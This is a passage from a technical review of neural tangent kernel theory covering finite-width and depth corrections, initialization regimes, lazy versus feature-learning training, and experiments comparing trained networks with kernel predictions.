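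Hanin and Nica proved in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) that for such networks the ratio E[Θ₀(x, x)²]/E[Θ₀(x, x)]² lies within constant factors of e^(5L/n). If the depth L and width n grow together, the kernel stays random however large the network becomes. The kernel becomes deterministic in the limit of Jacot and colleagues only because the depth is fixed.

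Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact value of this ratio when depth and width are both large. With λ = L/n, and an input dimension much smaller than the width, it is

(e^(5λ)/2λ) × [1 − (1 − e^(−4λ))/4λ].

The table uses this formula to estimate the standard deviation of the kernel for several network shapes.

| Depth-to-width ratio L/n | Example | Standard deviation of Θ₀(x, x), relative to its mean |
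|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 layers of 1,000 neurons | 19% |
| 0.05 | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons | 45% |
| 0.1 | 10 layers of 100 neurons | 67% |
| 0.2 | 20 layers of 100 neurons | 106% |
| 0.5 | 50 layers of 100 neurons | 243% |

St-Arnaud and colleagues note that depth-to-width ratios are normally small in practice. But even at a ratio of 0.05, the kernel of a plain ReLU network varies by almost half its mean from one random initialization to the next.

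If the layers have different widths, the sum of 1/nₗ over the layers replaces L/n, so the narrowest layers contribute the most. In a network with nine layers of 1,000 neurons and one of 50, the narrow layer contributes 0.02 to the sum and the other nine contribute 0.009 together.

Depth also affects how much the kernel moves once training begins. Hanin and Nica showed that the first step of gradient descent on a single input changes Θ(x, x), relative to its mean, by an amount proportional to

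(L²/(n n₀)) e^(5L/n),

where n₀ is the number of inputs. At fixed depth this shrinks as 1/n, in line with the infinite-width theory. At fixed width, doubling the depth makes the change more than four times as large.

### Ordered, critical and chaotic initialization

These results assumed a weight variance of 2/n. Let the variance be σ²/n instead, and let χ be the factor by which the expected squared gradient changes as it passes back through one layer:

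χ = σ² E[φ′(h)²],

where h is the Gaussian input to a neuron. An initialization is ordered if χ is below 1, so that gradients vanish with depth, and chaotic if χ is above 1, so that they explode. At χ = 1 it is critical, or at the "edge of chaos".

For the ReLU, the slope φ′ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so χ = σ²/2 and the critical value of σ² is 2. He initialization, a standard choice for ReLU networks, also uses this variance. Over 20 layers, σ² = 1.5 shrinks the expected squared gradient to 0.3% of its size, and σ² = 3 multiplies it by about 3,300.

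Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that when depth L and width n grow to infinity together, the relative variance of the kernel grows exponentially with L/n for critical and chaotic initialization, but tends to zero for ordered initialization. In an ordered network, the gradient shrinks as it propagates backward, so the last few layers contribute almost all of the kernel, and the randomness of a few wide layers averages out.

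The infinite-width description holds best for deep ordered networks, but these are hard to train. In 2020 experiments, Seleznova and Kutyniok trained ReLU and tanh networks of width 256 on 128 handwritten digits. The kernel changed little in ordered networks of any depth and a great deal in deep chaotic ones, with critical networks in between. But most ordered networks with 20 layers never reached a low training loss. Their kernel gives almost the same value for every pair of inputs, so most of its eigenvalues are tiny and the networks take very long to fit the corresponding patterns. The kernel may have stayed stable partly because these networks learned so little.

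Drawing the weights differently can reduce the fluctuations while keeping the network at the critical point. In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) found that for activation functions such as tanh and the sine, orthogonal weight matrices, which are rotations or reflections up to a scale factor, remove the leading fluctuations, of order L/n. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every signal exactly, whereas a matrix of independent Gaussian weights does so only on average.

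### Other architectures and larger datasets

The ratio L/n is specific to networks that draw fresh weights for every layer. A recurrent network applies the same matrix W at each step of a sequence, so it amplifies the same directions every time. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) derives an exact formula for the expected squared length of the signal in linear recurrent networks with Gaussian weights. Infinite-width theory predicts that this quantity stays at its initial value, but at width 10,000 the exact formula puts it 4% higher after 100 steps, 82% higher after 200 and almost ten times as high after 300. The approximation fails once the number of steps is comparable to √n, here 100, while a feedforward network of this width would need thousands of layers to deviate as much. In residual networks, by contrast, each layer adds a small change to its input. If these changes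 are scaled suitably, depth and width can grow together without creating a new regime.

Dataset size may matter as much as depth. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose width is proportional to the number of training examples. Their predictions can differ strongly from those at infinite width, although in fully connected networks most of the effect is to multiply the kernel by a single number. In convolutional networks the correction also depends on position in the image. The paper proposes the ratio of examples to width as a more fundamental guide to finite networks than the usual division into lazy training and feature learning. Its results concern Bayesian averages over networks, so they apply only indirectly to a single network trained by gradient descent.

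### Corrections in powers of 1/n

Instead of bounding the deviations, one can calculate them. The average kernel at initialization has an expansion

E[Θ₀(x, x′)] = Θ(x, x′) + Θ⁽¹⁾(x, x′)/n + Θ⁽²⁾(x, x′)/n² + …,

which begins with the infinite-width kernel. The variances of the kernel entries have similar expansions, as do their correlations with one another and with the network's outputs. All of these start at order 1/n because the kernel does not fluctuate at infinite width.

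Calculating how the kernel changes in training takes further quantities. The rate of change of the kernel depends on a third-order object that contains second derivatives of the network, whose own rate of change depends on a fourth-order object, and so on. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) writes the chain for the squared loss as

dOₛ/dt = −Oₛ₊₁ (f − y),

where O₁ is the output, O₂ is the NTK, and the product runs over the training examples. To first order in 1/n the chain stops early, because only two more kinds of object beyond the NTK matter.

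The algebra is still long, since every correction in one layer depends on several from the layer before. *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2026) organizes it with a method from particle physics that represents each term by a small graph. Fixed rules turn each graph into a formula and give its power of 1/n. To find a correction, one draws every graph allowed at the chosen order and adds up the formulas. Θ⁽¹⁾ has five graphs. Two carry forward the corrections to the average kernel and average covariance from the previous layer, and three account for the previous layer's fluctuations.

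Guillen and colleagues compared the first-order result with the average kernel of 100,000 randomly initialized networks at the fourth layer. The networks used the GeLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The corrected kernel matched the average closely from a width of about 20. This tests only the average kernel at initialization, and the kernel of a single network of width 20 can still be far from that average.

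They also proved that for ReLU networks the average of Θ₀(x, x) equals its infinite-width value at every width, so all the error on the diagonal comes from fluctuations around that value. For pairs of different inputs, the average depends on width.

Another of their theorems concerns critical initialization. If a network is critical at infinite width, then no statistic of the kernel grows exponentially with depth at any order in 1/n. That is compatible with the factor e^(5L/n), whose expansion is

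1 + 5L/n + ½(5L/n)² + …

Each order contains only a power of L, and the sum of all the orders gives the exponential. At width 100, a first-order correction is adequate for four layers, where the first two terms give 1.20 and the full exponential gives 1.22. It is inadequate for 20 layers, where they give 2 and 2.72.

### Convolutional networks and a kernel that rotates

Matveev, Esser and colleagues (*Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, 2026) tested whether the depth-to-width ratio also governs convolutional networks with C channels per layer. They trained tanh networks with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels to tell airplanes from frogs in 2,048 small color images. The weight variances covered the ordered, critical and chaotic ranges. For each setting, they ran full-batch gradient descent from three random starts until the mean squared error fell to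 0.1 or for at most 100,000 steps.

To measure the spread at initialization, they estimated the relative variance of Θ₀(x, x) from 1,000 random starts for each of 16 images. As in fully connected networks, it grew with L/C for critical and chaotic initialization and stayed small for ordered initialization. At critical initialization, the results for different numbers of channels fell roughly on a single curve once L and C were large enough, so L/C alone nearly determined the relative variance. At chaotic initialization, the curves differed, so the relative variance also depended on the number of channels separately from L/C.

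To measure how much the kernel changed during training, Matveev and colleagues treated the Gram matrices before and after training as two long vectors and calculated one minus the cosine of the angle between them. This quantity, the rotation, is zero if training only multiplies the kernel by a constant. Such a rescaling changes the speed of training but not the final predictor, because the constant cancels in Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y.

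Rotation generally increased with L/C for all three kinds of initialization, including the ordered one, where the kernel hardly varied between random starts. Among ordered networks, the rank correlation between initial spread and final rotation was only 0.45, where 1 would mean that both quantities rank the networks in the same order. With 256 channels, rotation increased tenfold with depth while the spread barely changed. The two quantities were more closely related for critical and chaotic initialization.

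This need not contradict the finding that deep ordered networks keep their kernel, because Seleznova and Kutyniok's theorem covers only the first step of gradient descent on fully connected ReLU networks, while Matveev and colleagues measured the kernel after as many as 100,000 steps. Matveev and colleagues also suggest that slow training may be part of the cause, since deep ordered networks can need more steps to reach the target error, which gives small changes more time to add up. A kernel that is the same from every random start may still change during training, so one has to measure it again afterwards.

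Matveev and colleagues repeated the experiment with fully connected networks, choosing the width so that each neuron had as many inputs as in the convolutional networks. For critical and chaotic initialization, the convolutional kernels rotated considerably more at the same initial spread. At small L/C, the convolutional kernels mostly kept their direction but changed substantially in size, while the fully connected kernels stayed nearly constant. A depth-to-width ratio that keeps a fully connected network's kernel almost fixed may therefore be too large to do the same for a convolutional network.

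## Why the kernel changes in training, and what a fixed kernel cannot learn

How far the kernel moves depends on the scale of the network's output as well as its depth and width. Depending on that scale, the kernel can stay almost fixed in a narrow network or change substantially in an infinitely wide one.

### Laziness comes from scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, coined the term lazy training and gave a general reason for it. If a network's output is multiplied by a large constant α, so that the prediction is αf(x; θ), and f starts at zero, then f only has to move from 0 to y/α to reach a label y. A small movement of the parameters is enough, and the gradients hardly change over such a short distance. The argument does not involve width and applies to almost any differentiable model.

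For the squared loss, the gradients change much less than the loss does, in relative terms, if

‖αf₀ − y‖ ‖∇²f‖ / (α ‖∇f‖²) ≪ 1,

where f₀ is the column of initial outputs on the training set, and ∇f and ∇²f are the first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. As long as αf₀ stays bounded, the left-hand side shrinks as 1/α.

A network without an activation function shows the effect exactly. Let its only input be the number 1, so that

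f = (α/n) Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ,

and choose starting weights for which the averages of uⱼ² and vⱼ² are both 1 and the sum of the products uⱼvⱼ is zero. The kernel is proportional to P, the average of uⱼ² + vⱼ². Let q be the average of uⱼvⱼ. Gradient flow keeps P² − 4q² constant. Since P starts at 2 and q at 0, and training ends when αq = y, the kernel ends at

√(1 + (y/α)²)

times its initial value. For a label of 1, this factor is 10 at α = 0.1, 1.41 at α = 1 and 1.005 at α = 10. The width n does not appear in it. A network with two hidden neurons and α = 10 is lazier than one with a million neurons and α = 1.

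Chizat and colleagues proved that if the network's initial output is zero, then over any fixed training time its parameters move by order 1/α and its predictions stay within order 1/α of the linearized version's. A guarantee for unlimited time also requires a strongly convex loss, such as squared error, and a Gram matrix without zero eigenvalues. Larger initial weights can also make training lazy. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, doubling every initial weight multiplies the output by four, which acts like setting α = 4 if the initial output stays small.

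Simon and colleagues repeated one of the original demonstrations using a network with 200 hidden neurons, trained to imitate a network with three. At α = 0.1 the weights grew and clustered around the three directions the smaller network used. At α = 30 they barely moved, although the loss still fell. Lazy training can also reduce accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, Chizat and colleagues measured 61.7% for a wide convolutional network trained lazily and 89.7% for the same architecture trained normally.

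### Infinite width with and without a fixed kernel

Setting α = √n in the example turns the factor α/n into 1/√n, which is the NTK parameterization. The kernel then grows by a factor of √(1 + y²/n), which tends to 1 as the width n grows. Width leads to laziness here because the parameterization raises α along with it. If α stays at 1, the factor is 1/n, and the kernel grows by 41% for a label of 1 however wide the network is. This is called the mean-field scaling, a name taken from physics, because at infinite width one follows the distribution of weights across all neurons instead of each neuron separately.

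A prefactor of 1/n makes the gradients smaller, so the learning rate has to grow with n to keep the training speed constant. The table gives the order of magnitude of each quantity for a network with one hidden layer.

| | NTK scaling | Mean-field scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate | 1 | n |
| Output at initialization | 1 | 1/√n |
| Movement of each hidden weight | 1/√n | 1 |
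| Change in the output | 1 | 1 |
| Relative change in the kernel | at most 1/√n | 1 |

Chizat and colleagues trained networks of increasing width under both scalings. The task was again to imitate three neurons, now with 100 inputs. Under the 1/n scaling, the test error stayed close to zero as the width grew, while under the 1/√n scaling, the wide networks generalized poorly.

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to deep networks. They showed why the standard initialization needs a learning rate of order 1/n, where n is the network's width. The kernel stays fixed at that rate. An update to a hidden layer is correlated with the signal that passes through it, so its effects on the output add up in proportion to n instead of √n. A larger learning rate therefore makes the output grow without bound as the width increases.

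The maximal update parameterization (μP) makes the initial output smaller than in the NTK parameterization by a factor of √n and rebalances the learning rates. If one counts factors such as 1/√n as part of the weights, the NTK parameterization trains the input weights at a rate of order 1 and all others at order 1/n. In μP, the rates are of order n for the input weights, 1 for weights between hidden layers and 1/n for the output weights. Every layer then changes as much as it can without making the activations or the output grow with width. For one hidden layer, μP is equivalent to the mean-field scaling.

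Yang and Hu classified all scalings in which the initial weights and learning rates are powers of the width n. They excluded scalings that make training explode or leave the output unchanged. Each of the rest either lets the activations of the last hidden layer change by order 1 or reduces training to gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but not both. The proof assumes tanh or smoothed ReLU activations and a number of training steps that does not grow with n. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the result to adaptive optimizers, which rescale the step for each parameter.

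Infinitely wide networks therefore do not always have a fixed kernel, and Simon and colleagues say it is now widely accepted that these networks can learn features. But the feature-learning limit is harder to use because it has no general closed formula like the one for kernel regression, so one has to track the distributions of the weights through every step of training.

### What a fixed kernel costs in data

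Sparse parity, where the label is the product of k of the d inputs, illustrates the disadvantage of a fixed kernel. For d = 30 and k = 3, the label could depend on any of C(30, 3) = 4,060 triples of inputs.

Suppose that the inputs are uniformly random and that the kernel treats all coordinates alike. After N examples, kernel regression can only produce weighted sums of the N functions k(x, xᵢ), whatever the labels are. The 4,060 parities are orthogonal to one another, so a space of N dimensions captures, on average, at most a fraction N/4,060 of a parity's squared length. By symmetry this average applies to every triple. The mean squared error, averaged over random training sets, therefore satisfies

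error ≥ 1 − N/C(d, k),

where a prediction of zero everywhere has error 1. With 406 examples the error is at least 0.9, and reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 3,654.

The theorem applies only to a kernel chosen before the labels are known. If the kernel is not symmetric, the bound still holds on average over the triples, so a kernel that does better on one triple does worse on others. The NTK of a fully connected network is symmetric in the required sense. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) shows that this kernel is even unaffected by rotations of the input, and that any such kernel gives all parities of k bits the same eigenvalue.

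The counting argument does not help with the parity of all d bits, because there is only one such function. For this function, the same paper proves that a rotation-invariant kernel needs at least 2^(d−1) × (1 − √ε) examples to bring the error below ε. With 30 bits and ε = 0.25, the minimum is about 268 million examples.

Far fewer examples are enough to identify the triple. A wrong triple matches the labels of 20 random examples with probability 2⁻²⁰, so checking all 4,060 candidates would almost certainly leave only the right one. Barak (2022) therefore describes sparse parity as statistically easy but computationally hard in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

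In Barak's experiments, a variety of trained networks did learn sparse parities, usually after a long plateau and a sudden drop in the loss. The number of steps they needed grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k. During the plateau, the gradient was slightly larger for the relevant bits, and training gradually amplified that difference before it showed in the loss.

The proven advantage on uniform inputs is mainly in network size. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee using on the order of dᵏ examples, and that exponent is no better than the one in the kernel's lower bound. But the width it requires depends only on k, while the number of features a fixed-feature method needs grows as d raised to a power proportional to k. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a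 network with on the order of 5ᵏ neurons needs only about k log d steps if each step uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. But each step averages over a very large batch, so the total number of examples is still high.

Networks have a clearer advantage when the inputs contain some information about which bits matter. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) describes a result by Daniely and Malach in which some inputs are uniform and the rest contain this information. Gradient descent then reaches a small error with a number of neurons and steps polynomial in d. Any kernel method of polynomial dimension and norm has a hinge loss (a common classification loss) of at least 1/3, compared with 1 for predicting zero everywhere.

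Other separations concern the number of examples needed. For a class of deep target networks with L layers and Gaussian inputs, *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) proves that a suitable network needs polynomially many examples, while kernel regression with any kernel needs more than C(d, 2^(L−1))/1000 for 99% of the targets. This lower bound exceeds every polynomial in d when L grows slowly with d.

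Modular addition is the task of predicting the remainder of a + b after division by p. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) proves that kernel methods must train on a constant fraction of all p² pairs, whereas networks that learn features need fewer. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes how such features arise when the initial weights are very small. Neurons first turn toward whatever best matches the remaining error, with little effect on the output. Then one neuron grows large enough to change the output, and the loss drops. For modular addition with a quadratic activation, the features are waves of different frequencies, and the network learns them from strongest to weakest in the target.

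All these targets have a hidden structure that a network can learn. A fixed kernel may do almost as well as a network on a target without such structure, like the smooth quadratic function discussed earlier.

### Classifiers trained with cross-entropy

The loss can also make the kernel change. For two classes, the cross-entropy of one example is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the output, with its sign reversed for one of the classes. This loss is positive at every finite margin, so training keeps pushing m upward. With a constant kernel Θ and a single example,

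dm/dt = Θ/(1 + eᵐ),

and m eventually grows like ln(Θt). The error 1/(1 + eᵐ) falls only as 1/t, so its total over time is infinite, and the proof of a constant kernel for general losses does not apply.

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that the kernel cannot stay near its infinite-width value forever. At every finite width there are two inputs for which

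supₜ |Θₜ(x, x′) − Θ(x, x′)| ≥ λ₀/(2N²),

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width Gram matrix on the N training examples. The theorem covers fully connected and residual ReLU networks with labels 0 and 1, trained by gradient flow on the cross-entropy for unlimited time.

The proof is by contradiction. If the kernel stayed close to its limit, its smallest eigenvalue would stay positive and the loss would fall to zero. The outputs on the training examples would then have to grow without bound. In a network of finite width, this can happen only if some weights also grow without bound, which would make the kernel do the same.

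With 1,000 examples and λ₀ = 0.1, the bound is only 5 × 10⁻⁸. The theorem therefore rules out convergence over all time but does not show that the kernel changes noticeably. The experiments suggest that it does. Yu and colleagues trained a network of width 2,000 on six points around a circle with alternating labels, and both its outputs and its kernel kept growing over 10,000 steps. Kernel values at three selected points also grew when they trained a network of width 500 to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They give no rate for the growth and leave open whether the kernel tends to infinity.

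This is consistent with the infinite-width theorems, which hold for a training time fixed before the width goes to infinity. In the linear example with the NTK parameterization, the kernel has grown by 41% when the output reaches √n. Under cross-entropy the output reaches √n at any width, but the margin grows logarithmically, so this takes a time of order e^√n, which is about 10⁴ at width 100 and 10⁴³ at width 10,000. Datasets harder to fit than a single example require the weights to move further, so the kernel can change much sooner, as it did on the circle.

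### The dispute over feature learning

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that because hidden neurons do not change in the NTK limit, a neuron that detects cars would have to exist at initialization, which it considers extremely unlikely. The post makes the same claim about the Gaussian process (GP) limit. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, agree that the internal representations in that limit do not depend on the training labels.

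According to the post, such models therefore cannot do transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a second from less data. Yang and Hu prove a version of this claim. In the NTK limit, training on the first task brings no benefit if the output layer is then replaced with a new one, even if all layers continue to train. Their theorem does not cover cases that keep the old output layer.

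The commenter johnswentworth first objected that the post's calculation covered only one training step. The author replied that Jacot and colleagues had proved the result for any number of steps, and the commenter accepted this. A second objection was that features need not be single neurons, since interpretability researchers often study weighted combinations of many neurons. The author conceded that some combinations change by order 1, including the network's own output, and suspected, without a proof, that all the combinations that change are of this kind.

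The commenter also pointed out that training on the first task changes the starting point for the second, which can affect the solution the network finds. In reply, the author weakened the claim to "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible". If both tasks involve eyes, for instance, this transfer helps only if the eyes relate to the output in the same way in both. Reversing the sign of the second task's labels would make the transfer harmful.

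Another commenter noted that the infinite-width kernel can approximate any function, so its features might already be good enough. The author replied that approximating a function is different from learning it efficiently, since a fixed set of features may be able to approximate a function but still need far too many examples to learn it. The author called this a conjecture for the NTK in general, but the bound above proves it for sparse parities.

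St-Arnaud and Carvalho reopened the dispute in 2026 by training ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measuring how far the last hidden layer moved. At width 10,000, the largest change in any one neuron was only about 0.10, but the length of the whole layer's change was 4.9. At width 30,000, the figures were 0.14 and 10.6. They conclude that a lazy network's features evolve in aggregate. They also argue that Yang and Hu's negative result depends on networks without a nonlinearity. Yang and Hu did use such networks in their word-embedding experiment, where the NTK's embeddings were essentially random, but Yang and Hu's classification theorem assumes a tanh or a smoothed ReLU.

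The measurements are weak evidence about the kernel limit. In theory, as the width grows, the change in a single neuron shrinks and the length of the layer's total change levels off, but both increased in these measurements. The networks may therefore not have been in the lazy regime.

The two sides also measure change differently. St-Arnaud and Carvalho prove that the inner product of two inputs' hidden activations changes during training, while Yang and Hu divide this inner product by the width n. In the NTK limit, the undivided product is of order n and changes by at most order √n, so the relative change vanishes as n grows. A new output layer trained on those activations would behave as if the network had never been trained on the first task.

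## How trained networks compare with the predictions

Some of the theory's predictions may still be accurate even if the kernel changes during training. To test them, researchers train a finite network and compare its results with the kernel's predictions from the same data. Some use the infinite-width kernel, while others use the empirical kernel at initialization, which amounts to linearizing the network at its starting weights.

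### Early agreement on training curves

In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 CIFAR-10 images to tell horses from planes. They used full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate. The network's training and test losses, its outputs on individual images, and even its individual weights stayed close to those of the linearized network.

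The empirical kernel at initialization predicted training better than the infinite-width kernel did. In a wide network, the initial kernel differs randomly from its infinite-width limit by more than it changes during training. Using the network's measured kernel avoids the error from that initial difference.

Another experiment tested the predicted distribution of outputs on 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of width 8,192 and trained on only 128 examples. For inputs between two training points, the mean and spread of the outputs across random initializations followed the formulas throughout training.

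Lee and colleagues' largest test used a wide residual network, a convolutional image classifier with shortcuts between layers. The network had 1,024 channels in every layer, and they trained it on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images using stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Its loss and accuracy curves again resembled those of its linearized version. They suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks might be in the kernel regime.

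Arora and colleagues took these results to show agreement only over the first few iterations. They also found that linearizing a network of practical size can lower accuracy by 5 percentage points, even on the easy task of telling airplanes from cars. They therefore used the exact infinite-width kernel for their own comparison.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks with their infinite-width kernels, without data augmentation or batch normalization (a rescaling of activations that eases training). Some of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over the whole image before the last layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

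| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4% accuracy, about 10 points more than any earlier fixed kernel. With pooling and at least four layers, the networks were 5 to 7 points better. Without pooling, the kernel was ahead up to six layers and then fell behind. Going from 3 to 21 layers added almost 16 points to the network's accuracy, while the kernel's varied by no more than 2, so the infinite-width kernel does not account for most of the gain from depth here.

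In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the possible causes of a gap in accuracy. Their fully connected networks had three layers of width 2,048, and their convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels. In the basic setting, they trained with a small learning rate and no regularization. They also averaged the outputs of 64 networks with different random initializations, since kernel regression predicts only the average. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for the NTK parameterization.

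| | Fully connected | Convolutional, no pooling | Convolutional, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 46 | 61 | 81 |
| Average of 64 networks | 58 | 71 | 85 |
| Average of 64 linearized networks | 58 | 65 | did not converge |
| Infinite-width kernel | 58 | 67 | 77 |

For fully connected networks, the entire 12-point gap came from random initialization, and averaging removed it. For convolutional networks without pooling, the averaged networks beat the averaged linearized ones by 6 points. Averaging removes the effect of initialization from both, so this difference must come from the kernel changing during training. This fits the finding that the kernels of convolutional networks rotate more than those of fully connected networks.

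With pooling, the linearized network also mispredicts the speed of training. Pooling shrinks the kernel's smallest eigenvalues relative to its largest by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels. After more than 10 million steps, the linearized network still had a training accuracy below 90% and a test accuracy of about 70%. The actual network fitted its training data without this difficulty.

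One qualitative prediction did hold. At infinite width, a convolutional network without pooling gains nothing from applying the same filters everywhere in the image, and the 512-channel network lost accuracy on shifted images as quickly as a fully connected one. A narrower network with 128 channels and weight decay, which pulls all weights toward zero, was much more robust to shifts.

Ordinary training practices widen the gap between trained networks and the kernel. Weight decay and early stopping together raised the accuracy of the convolutional network without pooling from 61% to 76%, well above the kernel's 67%. Kernel ridge regression has no equivalent of weight decay, because its penalty corresponds to distance from the initial weights rather than from zero. Learning rates above the threshold at which the linearized network diverges also helped in most cases.

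Preprocessing can narrow the gap again. A tuned form of whitening, which reduces the correlations between pixels, raised the pooling kernel's accuracy to 83%, within 2 percentage points of networks trained on the same whitened images. A single accuracy figure is therefore an unreliable measure of how well the theory fits.

### How accuracy grows with data

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares how quickly test error falls as the training set grows. This error often falls roughly as N^(−β), where N is the number of training examples. The exponent β depends less on tuning than the error at any one dataset size does.

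A convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer was trained to tell dogs from horses. The images came from CIFAR-5m, a large set of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The network and both kernels used the NTK parameterization and the same optimizer settings, so all three must coincide at infinite width. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponent β, since halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

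| | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Empirical kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

Widths of 16 and 1,024 gave exponents of 0.276 and 0.279, still well above the kernels'. The network also kept its advantage with full-batch gradient descent, without momentum and without early stopping. Dividing the learning rate by ten lowered the exponent to 0.262, and tripling the rate raised the exponent to 0.333.

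A network that outperforms its kernel must eventually get worse as it widens, because the two agree at infinite width. Vyas and colleagues saw the start of this decline with 4,000 training images, where the network's test error first fell with width and then rose toward the kernel's. The rise was clearer in a five-layer network with up to 4,096 channels, trained on 1,000 photographs of house numbers to tell odd digits from even ones. The theory thus correctly describes the limit that the network approaches, but practical widths are far from it.

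The match also ended early in training. With 64,000 images, the 64-channel network and its initial empirical kernel had similar test errors for about 140 batches, or half a pass through the data. The network then did better than the initial kernel, and its own kernel kept improving for the rest of the run of almost 12,000 batches. A test that covers only the first few hundred steps can therefore support the theory even if the final network is very different from what the theory predicts.

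Vyas and colleagues do not claim that every dataset and architecture behaves this way, but they point out that the theorems need a width much larger than the number of training examples, and in nearly all practical networks it is smaller. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also reports that adding data changed how the empirical kernel's trace (the sum of its eigenvalues) developed during training and reduced the kernel's effective rank (roughly the number of eigenvalues that matter).

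### Optimization, uncertainty and forgetting

The theory has also inspired algorithms and practical advice. Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023) tested three such uses in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*.

The first was natural gradient descent. Let J be the matrix of gradients with one row per training example, so that JJᵀ is the empirical kernel's Gram matrix. Ordinary gradient descent fits patterns with small eigenvalues slowly. For the squared loss, the natural gradient step corrects for this:

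θ ← θ − η Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(f − y).

If the network is linear in its parameters, this step changes the outputs by −η(f − y). All error patterns therefore shrink at the same rate, and a single step with η = 1 fits the labels exactly.

A 2019 theorem by Zhang, Martens and Grosse guarantees fast convergence for real networks under two conditions. The smallest eigenvalue λ of the initial Gram matrix must be positive, and the gradients must be stable:

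‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ (C/3)√λ, with C ≤ ½,

for every θ within a distance 3‖y − f₀‖/√λ of the starting point θ₀. Wenger and colleagues drew random parameters at exactly this distance and calculated the C that each one required. One value above ½ is enough to show that the stability condition fails.

The first experiment used the setting of the theorem, a ReLU network with one hidden layer in which only the first layer of weights trains, and 16 data points with two input coordinates each. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, but the required C stayed above ½ at every width up to 10 million. The theoretical bound on the change in J shrinks only as n^(−1/6), where n is the width, and at that rate halving C requires a network 64 times as wide.

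Deeper fully connected networks also failed the stability condition. A ten-layer wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images failed it by many orders of magnitude, and using more images made the violation worse.

These results show that the guarantee does not apply, but they do not show that natural gradient descent is slow. Wenger and colleagues did not measure the optimizer's speed, and the theorem only shows that the conditions are sufficient, although the paper calls them necessary. The 16 points in their test also all lie on a quarter of the unit circle. Placing points close together makes λ small, which enlarges the region to check and tightens the tolerance.

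In the second test, which concerned uncertainty, a network with 128 neurons per layer and its infinite-width counterpart gave very different predictions and error bars on an illustrative regression problem. A network about ten times as wide was not much closer to the infinite-width results.

The main experiments used contextual bandits, problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's reward. A common rule picks the action with the highest value of

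predicted reward + γ × standard deviation,

where a larger γ means more exploration. The NeuralUCB algorithm comes with a near-optimal guarantee if γ follows a formula from infinite-width theory. In practice this formula gave such large values that the algorithm did almost nothing but explore.

Wenger and colleagues tested NeuralUCB on six standard classification datasets recast as bandit problems, using networks with two hidden layers of width 100 or 1,024. The theoretical γ did worse than every other method except random choice, and often did no better than random. The extra width made no visible difference. A constant γ of 0.01 did best, although one would not know this value in advance. Tuning the scale of the uncertainty to the observed data did almost as well. The original NeuralUCB experiments also used a constant γ.

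The successful methods still calculated the standard deviation from the empirical kernel of the trained network. The experiment is therefore evidence against the infinite-width formula for γ, but the empirical kernel remained useful.

The third test was about continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in sequence and may lose accuracy on the earlier ones. An earlier study had found that wider networks forget less, and attributed this to lazy training, in which the weights barely move and so new tasks disturb old ones less. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for a two-layer network that learned handwritten digits at nine rotations. As the width grew, forgetting decreased and the relative movement of the weights approached zero.

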